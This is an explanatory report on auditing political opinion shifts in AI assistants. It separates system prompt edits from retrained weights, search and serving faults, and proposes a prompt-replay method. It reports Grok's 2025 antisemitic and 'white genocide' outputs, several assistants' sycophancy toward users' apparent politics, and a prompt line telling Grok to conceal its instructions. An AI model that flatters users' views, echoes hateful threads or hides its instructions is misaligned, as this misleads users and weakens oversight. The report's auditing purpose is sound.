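# System Prompt Edits or Retrained Weights: Finding the Source of Political Opinion Shifts in Deployed AI Assistants

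## What can change when an assistant's political answers change

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok, is a software product that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to write one word or word fragment at a time. The company adds standing instructions, a search tool, filters, and the code that runs everything on its servers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) calls the result of training the *model* and the product people use the *assistant*. When an assistant starts to answer political questions differently, the cause may be a change in the model or in anything around it, and the two look alike to the user.

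### Weights and system prompts

A model consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine which word is likely to come next. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment across large collections of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from requests paired with good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several candidate answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights toward the kind of answer they preferred. Political leanings can enter at any of these stages, but the ranking stage requires explicit choices, because somebody has to write the rules raters use to rank answers about topics such as abortion.

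An assistant's weights change only when the company trains the model further or replaces it with a different one; "retraining" covers both. A company can do either without changing the product name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT within about a year, each with new training, so the name "GPT-4o" referred to a series of different weights.

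A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic's developer documentation page *System prompts* describes one that opens every conversation in the Claude apps. That prompt supplies current facts and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic edits it periodically, and these edits do not change the model's weights.

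An episode at OpenAI shows that a system prompt can be changed faster than a model's weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst of it, and on Monday began restoring the earlier weights, which took around 24 hours. Restoring the old weights was easier than producing better ones, which requires choosing new reward signals, training, running evaluations and testing the result with a small group of users.

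Prompt edits have limits, though. In a July 2025 post reproduced by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's extremes through the system prompt, but that the problem lay in the underlying model. When Grok 4 was found to look up Musk's own posts before answering on contested subjects, xAI adjusted its prompts and said a fix to the model itself was on the way, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). xAI and Musk are interested parties, and no outsider has the measurements behind their statements, but the pattern matches OpenAI's, with the prompt as the quick patch and retraining as the slower remedy. A quick edit can still do damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in April 2026, after several weeks of testing, the company added a single line about brevity to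 the prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it.

The source of a shift also determines whom it reaches. Businesses that use a model through its developer interface, or API, supply their own system prompts, so Anthropic's edits to the prompt of its Claude apps do not apply to them. Retraining does affect them if Anthropic serves the new weights through the API, so a bank's customer-service tool could start giving different political answers without anyone at the bank choosing the change.

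Responsibility is also easier to assign when the shift comes from a system prompt, because somebody wrote the prompt and a critic who obtains it can point to the sentence. A shift caused by training can rarely be traced this way. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o episode was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model flatter users. Even insiders may at first blame the wrong layer, or only one of two. During the episode, an OpenAI employee attributed the flattery to a system message with unintended effects. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts and found that the old one did tell the model to adapt to the user's tone. In its fuller account three days later, OpenAI blamed training and mentioned the prompt only as the place where it had applied a first fix.

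### The rest of the product

Several other parts of an assistant can move its answers while the weights and the system prompt both stay put.

Search results are the most obvious thing that can change. An assistant that searches the web bases its answers partly on what it finds, and the web changes by the hour. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI said Grok 4 had answered a question about its surname by searching the internet and finding a viral meme in which Grok had named itself "MechaHitler".

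On X, Grok replies inside public threads, so its input includes the earlier posts. After Grok posted a run of antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed old instructions that told it to follow the tone and context of the user. In the text that Willison reproduces, the company concedes that Grok had therefore reinforced leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech. A code update had inadvertently added the instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The same question in a different thread could have received a different reply.

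A classifier may block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter may stop or alter the model's answer before it reaches the user. During the same episode, xAI announced an output filter to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

Answers can also change because of the serving code, which turns the weights into text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The weights had not changed, and the faults affected API customers too. Product settings can also change. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount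 of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, then restored it in April after complaints. Nobody has shown that any of these faults shifted a political answer, but an outsider who has ruled out a prompt edit would still need to rule out causes like these before concluding that the model was retrained.

Finally, the company may send a question to a different model without saying so. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, notes that free ChatGPT users were at one point switched to a smaller model, GPT 5.4 mini, at busy times or after they used up their allowance. Two people asking the same question on the same afternoon could therefore get answers from different models. OpenAI also did not proactively announce the flattering GPT-4o update, which it had expected users to find subtle.

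### The question in symbols

To separate the possible causes of a shift, we can ask an assistant each question on a fixed political list many times and score every answer from 0 (most conservative) to 10 (most liberal). Y(W, S) is the average score with weights W and system prompt S, when search, thread, filters and serving code are held constant.

W₀ and S₀ are the weights and system prompt before a suspected change, W₁ and S₁ are those after it, and Y(W, S) is the assistant's measured answers under a given pair. The visible shift is the difference between Y(W₀, S₀) and Y(W₁, S₁). To work out how much of it comes from the new prompt and how much from the new weights, it would help to know Y(W₀, S₁), the old weights under the new prompt, and Y(W₁, S₀), the new weights under the old prompt. Users never see either combination, so outsiders have to reconstruct them, or find a substitute, from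 published prompts, API access and openly released weights. The two contributions may not add up to the whole shift, because a new prompt may bring out something that only the new weights contain, which statisticians call an interaction.

An assistant's average answer can also stay the same while its individual answers change. Timoneda points out that on a ten-point abortion scale, an assistant that always gives a balanced answer and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each group likes could both average 5. Timoneda found something close to this across two releases of Grok. The newer one, Grok 4.3, no longer shifted its answers on abortion toward liberal users, though it still shifted them toward conservative ones, and the average position stayed flat.

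### Why one changed answer proves nothing

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then, as Anthropic's postmortem explains, picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same question, asked twice a minute apart, can therefore get different answers.

Suppose an assistant that never changes answers yes to "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" 70 percent of the time and no otherwise. A user who asks once on Monday and once on Tuesday has a 42 percent chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting two different answers, which would look like a change of opinion. If the user asks 100 times each day, the two shares of yes answers will usually differ by no more than about 13 points by chance, so a fall from 70 to 40 percent would be hard to explain without a real change.

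An opinion shift is a change in the distribution of an assistant's answers to the same political questions that is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Social media posts provide very little evidence of such shifts. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right after xAI edited its instructions. The complaints cited a reply that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". They may well have been correct, but that reply alone could not confirm them, because thousands of people question Grok every day and post the answers that surprise them.

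How many times a test needs to be repeated depends on the answer format, because longer answers have more room to vary between runs. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) had six models answer survey items with a single letter, then ran the main part of the test three more times. In most cases, the models gave the same letter every time.

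### Refusals that pass for moderation

Assistants often decline to take a side on contested questions. Many audits score such a reply at the midpoint of the scale, as though it were a centrist opinion.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, varying only the political views the user revealed in passing, and then asked for a direct answer. Refusals were counted as a separate outcome. On abortion, GPT-5.5 declined 7 percent of the time, while the other five declined 76 to 100 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model looks moderate if refusals count as 5, but when it did answer, its average ranged from 0.09 (illegal in nearly all cases) for strongly conservative users to 8.21 for users at the liberal end. Timoneda tested the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models through their APIs, so the consumer apps, which have their own system prompts, may behave differently.

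Entering refusals as 5 can mislead anyone tracking a shift. If 40 of 100 replies score 9 and the other 60 are refusals entered as 5, the average is 6.6. Suppose the company then edits the system prompt to discourage opinions, and refusals rise to 90 while the remaining ten replies still score 9. The average falls to 5.4, which looks like a move to the right although no stated opinion has changed.

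Discarding refusals can also bias the results, because the remaining answers may be unrepresentative. Timoneda had only 65 answers from Claude on abortion, too few and too selectively given to pass the study's own checks. It is safer to report the refusal rate and the stance together.

### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether the apparent identity of the questioner affects a model's score. They gave six models, with no system prompt, the Political Compass Test, a typology quiz from the Pew Research Center and 1,540 items from Pew's opinion surveys, for which they also had answers from Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans. All six leaned left. They then repeated the most partisan items, changing only a short opening sentence, for example "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

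Without an introductory sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democratic respondents' answers on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan survey items. The conservative introduction lowered that share to 14 to 43 percent, depending on the model. A matching progressive introduction raised it only to 85 to 93 percent. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and the public's, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

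Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that a bare questionnaire already signals who is asking. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94 percent of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Asked which option that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. This evidence is good but not conclusive. A model's description of the questioner may not reflect what drives its answers, and a score that starts above 70 percent has far more room to fall than to rise, which must account for some of the asymmetry. Törnberg and Schimmel do not call the left lean an artefact, and they concede that they have no truly neutral wording for comparison.

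Two tests that introduce the questioner differently can produce a large apparent shift in a model that has not changed. Retraining can also change how readily a model goes along with its user, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. After such an update, conservative users might get more conservative answers while answers to an academic-sounding questionnaire move left, even if nobody at the company changed anything political.

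### Questions that nobody would type

Researchers who need thousands of prompts often make them by inserting topics into templates such as "Write an essay about X". Chalkidis compared templated prompts with prompts that another language model wrote to imitate real users. Three human annotators judged the imitations about as likely as genuine prompts to have come from a person, and the templated prompts clearly less likely.

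The wording of the prompts changed the result. Chalkidis scored GPT 5.4 mini's responses from −2 to +2, where negative scores on climate change mean a lean toward urgent action. On neutral requests for information about climate change, responses to templated prompts scored −1.63 and responses to natural ones −0.39. Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, responses to templated prompts were 0.48 from the midpoint on average, compared with 0.07 for natural prompts. The cause seems to be the phrase inserted into the template. For example, "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" already implies a judgement, which the response then reflects. Grok 4.3 gave similar results, though two models are a small sample.

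Keeping the wording the same across test dates removes much of this problem, since the same slant enters both averages. It does not help someone compare a score from one study in March with a score from another in July. The gap between the two question styles on climate change was larger than many of the political shifts such a comparison would be used to detect.

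## Grok's edited instructions in 2025

xAI changed Grok's instructions many times in 2025, and users, reporters and eventually the company itself put much of the wording on the public record. For each episode, we can therefore ask how well the evidence supports a prompt edit as the cause of what Grok posted.

The wording of an instruction is the most useful evidence, since anyone can check whether it calls for the behaviour in question. An admission by xAI is also strong evidence because the company has logs that nobody else has, though it may prefer one explanation to another. If the answers return to normal once xAI removes the text, that also suggests the prompt was the cause, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Timing alone is weak evidence, because xAI changed Grok often and in several places.

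### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within days, users were sharing screenshots in which it answered that Elon Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, and xAI patched the assistant. Two days later, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, the company added another patch to stop Grok from answering that the two men spread misinformation.

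X users discovered this second change by asking Grok who the biggest spreader of misinformation was and telling it to show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the output cited an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI, Musk was not involved, and xAI had reverted the edit as soon as users pointed it out.

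Outsiders rarely get better evidence than this. The instruction exactly matched the behaviour users saw, a co-founder confirmed it, and the company withdrew it. Nolan also got Grok to answer that Musk "amplifies disinformation", as one would expect once the block was gone, but does not say when that test took place.

The reversal did not restore all of the old answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), tests in April showed that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. Grok had also become more cautious about climate change and about Trump's approach to democracy. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to Grok's word probabilities. When someone called on xAI to be open about such controls as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point".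 Grok's web searches could also explain the change, since by April there was a good deal of coverage of this question online. The February edit explains the blocked answers, but nobody outside xAI has established why the later ones were softer.

### May: "white genocide" and the move to GitHub

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had often promoted, when users asked about baseball, cartoons and a photograph of a dog. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern. When one user asked Grok to confirm the salary of the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer, it replied about attacks on white farmers and the song "Kill the Boer" without mentioning baseball, then added that South African courts had called the genocide narrative "imagined". The new instruction, whatever its wording, seems to have forced the subject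 into the reply without fully replacing what the model had learned about it.

The replies stopped within a few hours. Outsiders already suspected the system prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit its prompt. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had obtained a purported text of the edit from Grok, but Platformer warned against trusting it because chatbots invent things, including facts about themselves.

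An AI assistant can fixate on one subject without a prompt edit. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to almost anything. Its researchers had found and amplified the internal features that represent the bridge, without any instruction in the prompt. That takes much more work than typing a sentence, so a prompt edit was the better guess for Grok in May, but a user would have had trouble distinguishing the two causes from the replies alone.

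xAI settled most of the question late on Thursday. It posted that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this broke the company's policies. The person had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. As Neowin (2025) noted, the company did not name anyone. xAI also said that it had restored the earlier prompt.

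The evidence for a prompt edit is strong in this case. xAI admitted the edit and said when it was made, and the behaviour stopped the same day. However, xAI described the edited text without quoting it, and the only available wording is the version that Grok produced for Tufekci, so outsiders cannot check how closely the replies followed the instruction.

xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to tighten its review of prompt changes, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The first prompt it published told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. From then on, outsiders could compare one published version with the next, and most of what they know about July comes from doing so, although the repository later turned out to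 have gaps.

### The reply about the Holocaust

On 15 May, the day after the South Africa replies, Grok answered a question about the Holocaust by questioning the death toll of six million Jews, which is beyond reasonable doubt. It wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" and that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The same reply called the scale of the tragedy undeniable.

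The May edit is an obvious possible cause of the Holocaust reply, and The Decoder considered it one. According to the text Grok gave Tufekci, the edit told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general, and the model might have applied that to the Holocaust. But if xAI had restored the earlier prompt by the time the South Africa replies stopped on 14 May, Grok was no longer running the edit when it gave the Holocaust reply. The ordinary prompt is another possible cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that an update from about that time told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, which could produce the same reply without an unauthorized edit.

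Reports disagree about whether xAI explained the reply. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not said whether the reply was connected to the edit. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* and Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) both report that xAI blamed the unauthorized change. Senators understood the company the same way in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The disagreement may come from Grok's own account. In headlines from the Guardian and TechCrunch, which Czopek lists, the bot blames a "programming error", and a reader could easily take a post by Grok for a statement by xAI. A chatbot has no special knowledge of why it produced an earlier reply, so such a post is not good evidence of the cause.

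By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about both the Holocaust and South Africa. The wording of the edit is not available and the time of its removal is unclear. Only timing and a disputed admission link the edit to the Holocaust reply, so the cause of that reply remains unclear.

### July: the published edit and the antisemitic posts

In June, Grok told a user that recent right-wing political violence had been worse than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a new version. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which xAI would use for training. The submissions that Czopek checked included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man. Musk had therefore publicly promised retraining two weeks before xAI edited the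 prompt.

On 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok posts antisemitic comments*. He did not say what had changed. At 7:01 p.m. Eastern on 6 July, xAI added new lines to the published prompt. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It was also not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them well, and never to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly.

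Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune that the prompt change explained the rightward tilt users were reporting. He dated the change to Monday, a day after it appeared on GitHub. The GitHub timestamp shows only when xAI published the text, which may have gone live earlier or later.

Some of the most inflammatory replies came before xAI published the edit. Over the weekend between Musk's announcement and the publication of the new lines, Grok repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood. It also blamed cuts backed by Musk and Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, which is hard to explain as a simple push to the right. The new instructions may have been live before xAI published them, something else may have changed, or Grok may already have been capable of such replies. The Verge suggested that xAI might have made other changes out of public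 view.

Grok's replies became far worse on Tuesday 8 July. After a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed in the floods "future fascists", Grok answered that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism" and used the antisemitic catchphrase "every damn time". When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". By then it was also posting instructions for harming a named man, according to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, announced a filter for hate speech, and deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that night. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports that Bluesky user Aaron Reichlin-Melnick was among those who spotted the deletion.

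Most observers connected the posts to Sunday's edit. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says the behaviour "appeared to stem" from it. At that point the evidence consisted of suggestive wording and timing. The deletion could not test the connection, because xAI had also switched the bot off and announced a filter.

### xAI's explanation of 8 July

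xAI's explanation changed over the following days. On 8 July it said that feedback from X users helped it update the model "where training could be improved", which suggested a problem with the weights. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". xAI (2025) posted a detailed explanation from Grok's account late on Friday 11 July, Pacific time, and most of the press reported it on the 12th.

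xAI blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it described as independent of the underlying language model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the company disabled the bot 16 hours later, at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. xAI published the full list of old instructions that the update had added to Grok's prompt. Among other things, the instructions told Grok that it was "maximally based", that it was extremely sceptical and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", that it must mention any news related to a post, and that it should reply "just like a human".

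To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which removal stops the fault. It identified three passages: the line about matching a post's tone and context, a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and an instruction to keep replies engaging without repeating the original post. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to echo the thread and put engagement ahead of its core values. The company deleted the added instructions and reran the X posts and threads that had triggered the replies to confirm that the problem was gone.

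In this report's terms, xAI described an unintended change to the system prompt that reached the bot through the serving code. If the account is right, the press correctly blamed the system prompt but picked out the wrong text in it. The timing supports xAI's account. Sunday's edit had been public for about 31 hours when the code update went live, whereas xAI noticed the bad replies within hours of the update. The "politically incorrect" line also soon came back in a slightly stricter form, and The Decoder, which followed the edits to 15 July, describes no second outburst. This is only modest further support, because by then the bot also had a hate-speech filter and perhaps a new model.

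There are also reasons to be cautious about xAI's explanation. Nobody outside xAI has seen the ablation results. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in xAI's published prompt history, so outsiders could not have found it. The emphasis on echoing threads does not account for every post. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok brought up "Cindy Steinberg" unprompted in other posts, including one that invoked Hitler. The explanation was convenient for xAI, because it cleared both the company's deliberate edit and its language model in the week it launched a new one.

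xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the model is also stronger than its tests can support. Ablation can show that Grok would not have posted these things without certain lines. It cannot show that another model would have responded to the same lines just as badly. The company's best evidence on this point is that no other service using its models was affected. But those other services do not reply inside hostile public threads, and xAI itself said that the threads were part of the trigger.

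The evidence that some text in the prompt set off the 8 July posts is good, and includes published wording, an admission and a reported reversal. Almost all the evidence on which text did it, and on how much the weights contributed, comes from xAI.

### The edits after Grok 4

On 9 July, the day after the shutdown, Musk launched Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3. xAI had planned the launch before the antisemitic posts.

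On 10 July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. According to Latin Times' *Musk rails against own idiotic AI chatbot model* (2025), it answered societal polarization fuelled by misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and said he would "fix that by morning" (WBUR, 2025). Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

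The next day's edit told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The prompt that xAI published after its apology, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that viewpoints from X users as well as the media were biased. It again allowed "politically incorrect" claims, this time if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question.

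The evidence that a prompt edit changed the fertility answer is fairly good but incomplete. Musk promised a change overnight, which is hardly long enough for retraining, and an edit with visible wording followed. But the wording does not mention birth rates, and xAI never said the edit had changed this answer. The comparison also uses single replies, which can differ by chance.

On 15 July xAI announced that it had adjusted the prompts to stop Grok 4 from taking its surname from a web meme and from looking up Musk's views before giving an opinion. In one new line, which Willison found on GitHub, xAI told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". In another file, it warned that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. By xAI's account,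 these edits were meant to correct behaviour that came from how the model reasoned and searched, and that no published instruction had asked for.

Reports conflict on what happened that day to the most controversial line, which permitted Grok to be politically incorrect. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says xAI seemed to have removed it. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it still in the published Grok 4 prompt, and The Decoder reported that xAI had brought it back. The most likely explanation is that Grok had more than one prompt, so reporters could have read different ones. Willison mentions separate files, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4's instructions contained the line after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's.

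### Steering or mistakes

Critics think this record shows deliberate steering. According to The Decoder, The New York Times concluded that xAI had systematically adjusted Grok to favour conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints. The Decoder called the July apology "a flimsy excuse". The Senate task force asked xAI about versions of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

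xAI describes errors that it found and fixed. On its account, an employee acted alone in February, someone bypassed review in May, and old code caused the trouble in July. Babuschkin even presented February as a success for openness, since users could read the prompt and report the bad line.

The case for deliberate steering is strongest for the published edits of 6 and 11 July. xAI wrote them on purpose, they answered complaints Musk had made in public, and the company restored the "politically incorrect" line after deleting it. Nobody at xAI has called these edits mistakes. The case for error is strongest for 8 July, since a company that wanted a more conservative Grok had little to gain from one that praised Hitler, and xAI switched Grok off to stop it. February and May are harder to judge because only xAI knows who made the edits and on whose authority. Both favoured Musk's views or his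 reputation, which looks suspicious, but reporters were also more likely to notice errors of that kind. The two sides mostly agree about the mechanism and disagree about intent, but knowing the intent would not show whether a given shift came from the prompt or the weights.

### A new model in the same week

The dates cannot separate prompt from weights in July, because too much changed at once:

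| Date in July 2025 | What changed | Part of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Musk announces an improved Grok | Not stated |
| 6 | xAI publishes the lines on biased media and "politically incorrect" claims | System prompt |
| 7 (11 p.m. Pacific) | A code update adds old instructions | System prompt, through serving code |
| 8 | xAI disables replies on X, announces a filter and deletes the "politically incorrect" line | Filter and system prompt |
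| 9 | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 | Weights |
| 11 | xAI adds lines on independence and distrust of mainstream media | System prompt |
| 15 | xAI adds lines against relying on Musk's views or on web sources about Grok | System prompt |

Comparing Grok's political answers on 5 July with those on 16 July means comparing two models as well as several sets of instructions. The reply bot on X may not have switched to Grok 4 on launch day, because xAI said in its July statement that it connects a new model to the bot only after testing it. If the bot had switched by 10 July, its two answers about threats to Western civilization came from the same weights, and the new prompt is the better explanation for the difference. If it switched that night, the new model could explain the difference instead.

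Separating the effects of prompt edits from those of retraining requires running the old and new prompts on the same weights. The New York Times later did this with several prompts xAI had used.

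## Replaying old prompts on one model

Prompt replay means running old and new system prompts on one fixed model and comparing the answers. In the notation introduced earlier, it measures Y(W, S₀) and Y(W, S₁). Grok's users saw the effects of each prompt combined with those of whatever weights, search results and filters xAI was running that week. Anyone with the text of the prompts and developer access to the model can rerun them side by side, even months later.

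### The procedure

A replay has five steps:

1. Choose one version of the model and use it throughout. A product name is not specific enough, since OpenAI repeatedly changed the weights behind "GPT-4o", so the auditor needs a version that the developer undertakes not to alter.
2. Collect the dated prompts and send each one, word for word, as the system prompt.
3. Ask the same political questions in the same words under every prompt, starting a new conversation each time.
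4. Repeat every question many times under every prompt, in shuffled order.
5. Score the answers without knowing which prompt produced them, count refusals separately, and compare the distributions.

Starting a new conversation for each question matters especially with Grok. When Timoneda added a question about gun control to conversations about abortion, Grok's answers on guns followed the user's views on abortion, while the other five systems' answers did not. If an auditor put a whole questionnaire into one conversation, the first answers could influence the later ones.

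Identical wording matters because changes in wording can change a model's answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models, 24 issues and five ways of prompting. The stance stayed the same in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and changing the language of the prompt moved stances the most. Shuffling the order of the runs helps separate the effects of the prompts from faults in the serving code. If an auditor ran the May prompt on Monday and the July prompt on Tuesday, a server fault on Tuesday could look like an effect of the July prompt.

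It also helps to check that changing the system prompt can change the answers to the test questions. In one experiment in *Political Plasticity* (2026), the system prompt told models to play a political consultant with a left-wing or right-wing position, and the models could answer only yes or no. To avoid biasing them, the sample answers that demonstrated the format covered topics such as whether to take off one's shoes indoors. An auditor could run two such partisan prompts alongside the real ones. If even the partisan prompts produced the same answers, finding no difference between the real prompts would tell the auditor very little.

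A replay changes only the system prompt and keeps the weights, questions and settings the same, so any difference larger than the variation between runs must come from the prompt. This controlled comparison is much stronger evidence than noticing that Grok's answers changed in the same week as its instructions.

The conclusion, however, applies only to the prompt as a whole and to the model tested. xAI's edit of 6 July added several lines at once, so replaying the prompts from before and after it cannot show which line made the difference. To find out, an auditor would have to remove the lines one at a time, as xAI did in its ablations after 8 July.

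### Separating an effect from chance

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this kind of comparison, adapted from a method for detecting copied system prompts. The auditor asks each question several times under each of two prompts. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The auditor then averages the lists for each prompt and measures how similar the two averages are.

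Next, the auditor runs a permutation test, which pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups, and measures the similarity again. Repeating this many times shows how much two groups tend to differ by chance. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits are at least as different as the original groups, the auditor concludes that the prompts produce different answers.

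Kröger and Barkett tried the test on pairs of short prompts, one neutral and one with a religious or conspiratorial slant, and on identical pairs as a control. Across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the test was right in 95 to 100 percent of comparisons. They then took Grok 4's published prompt and wrote a version biased toward a conservative Christian worldview. The test was right in all 50 comparisons, 13 of which involved no edit. The other 37 all used the same rewritten prompt, so the result shows that the test can reliably detect one edit to a long, realistic prompt, but not that it would detect the milder edits xAI made.

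The test also reacts to changes that have nothing to do with politics. Kröger and Barkett point out that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. The test doesn't show direction either, since a difference in meaning could be a move to the left or right or a change of tone. For political replays, applying the same shuffling to stance scores is more useful. The auditor can pool the scores from both prompts, split them at random many times, and see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one.

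An auditor needs more repeats to detect a smaller change. Suppose Grok answers yes to a question 70 percent of the time under the old prompt and 40 percent under the new one. About 40 answers per prompt give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent takes nearly 400 per prompt. An auditor who tests 41 questions separately at the 5 percent threshold should also expect about two false alarms, even if the edit did nothing.

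### The New York Times test of Grok

In September 2025, The New York Times published an analysis that applied this idea to Grok. According to The Decoder, the Times's reporters used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at various points to recreate Grok's older behaviour. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that they asked the questions repeatedly.

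The results, pieced together from several news summaries, were as follows:

| Date of prompt (2025) | Reported answers |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, for lack of "neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Answers overall swung clearly to the left; Grok called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
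| 11 July | More than half of the answers had moved right and about a third had moved left; Grok called the idea of many genders "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two |
| 15 July | No separate result reported; xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers |

The rightward moves were mostly on questions about government and the economy, while the leftward moves were mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

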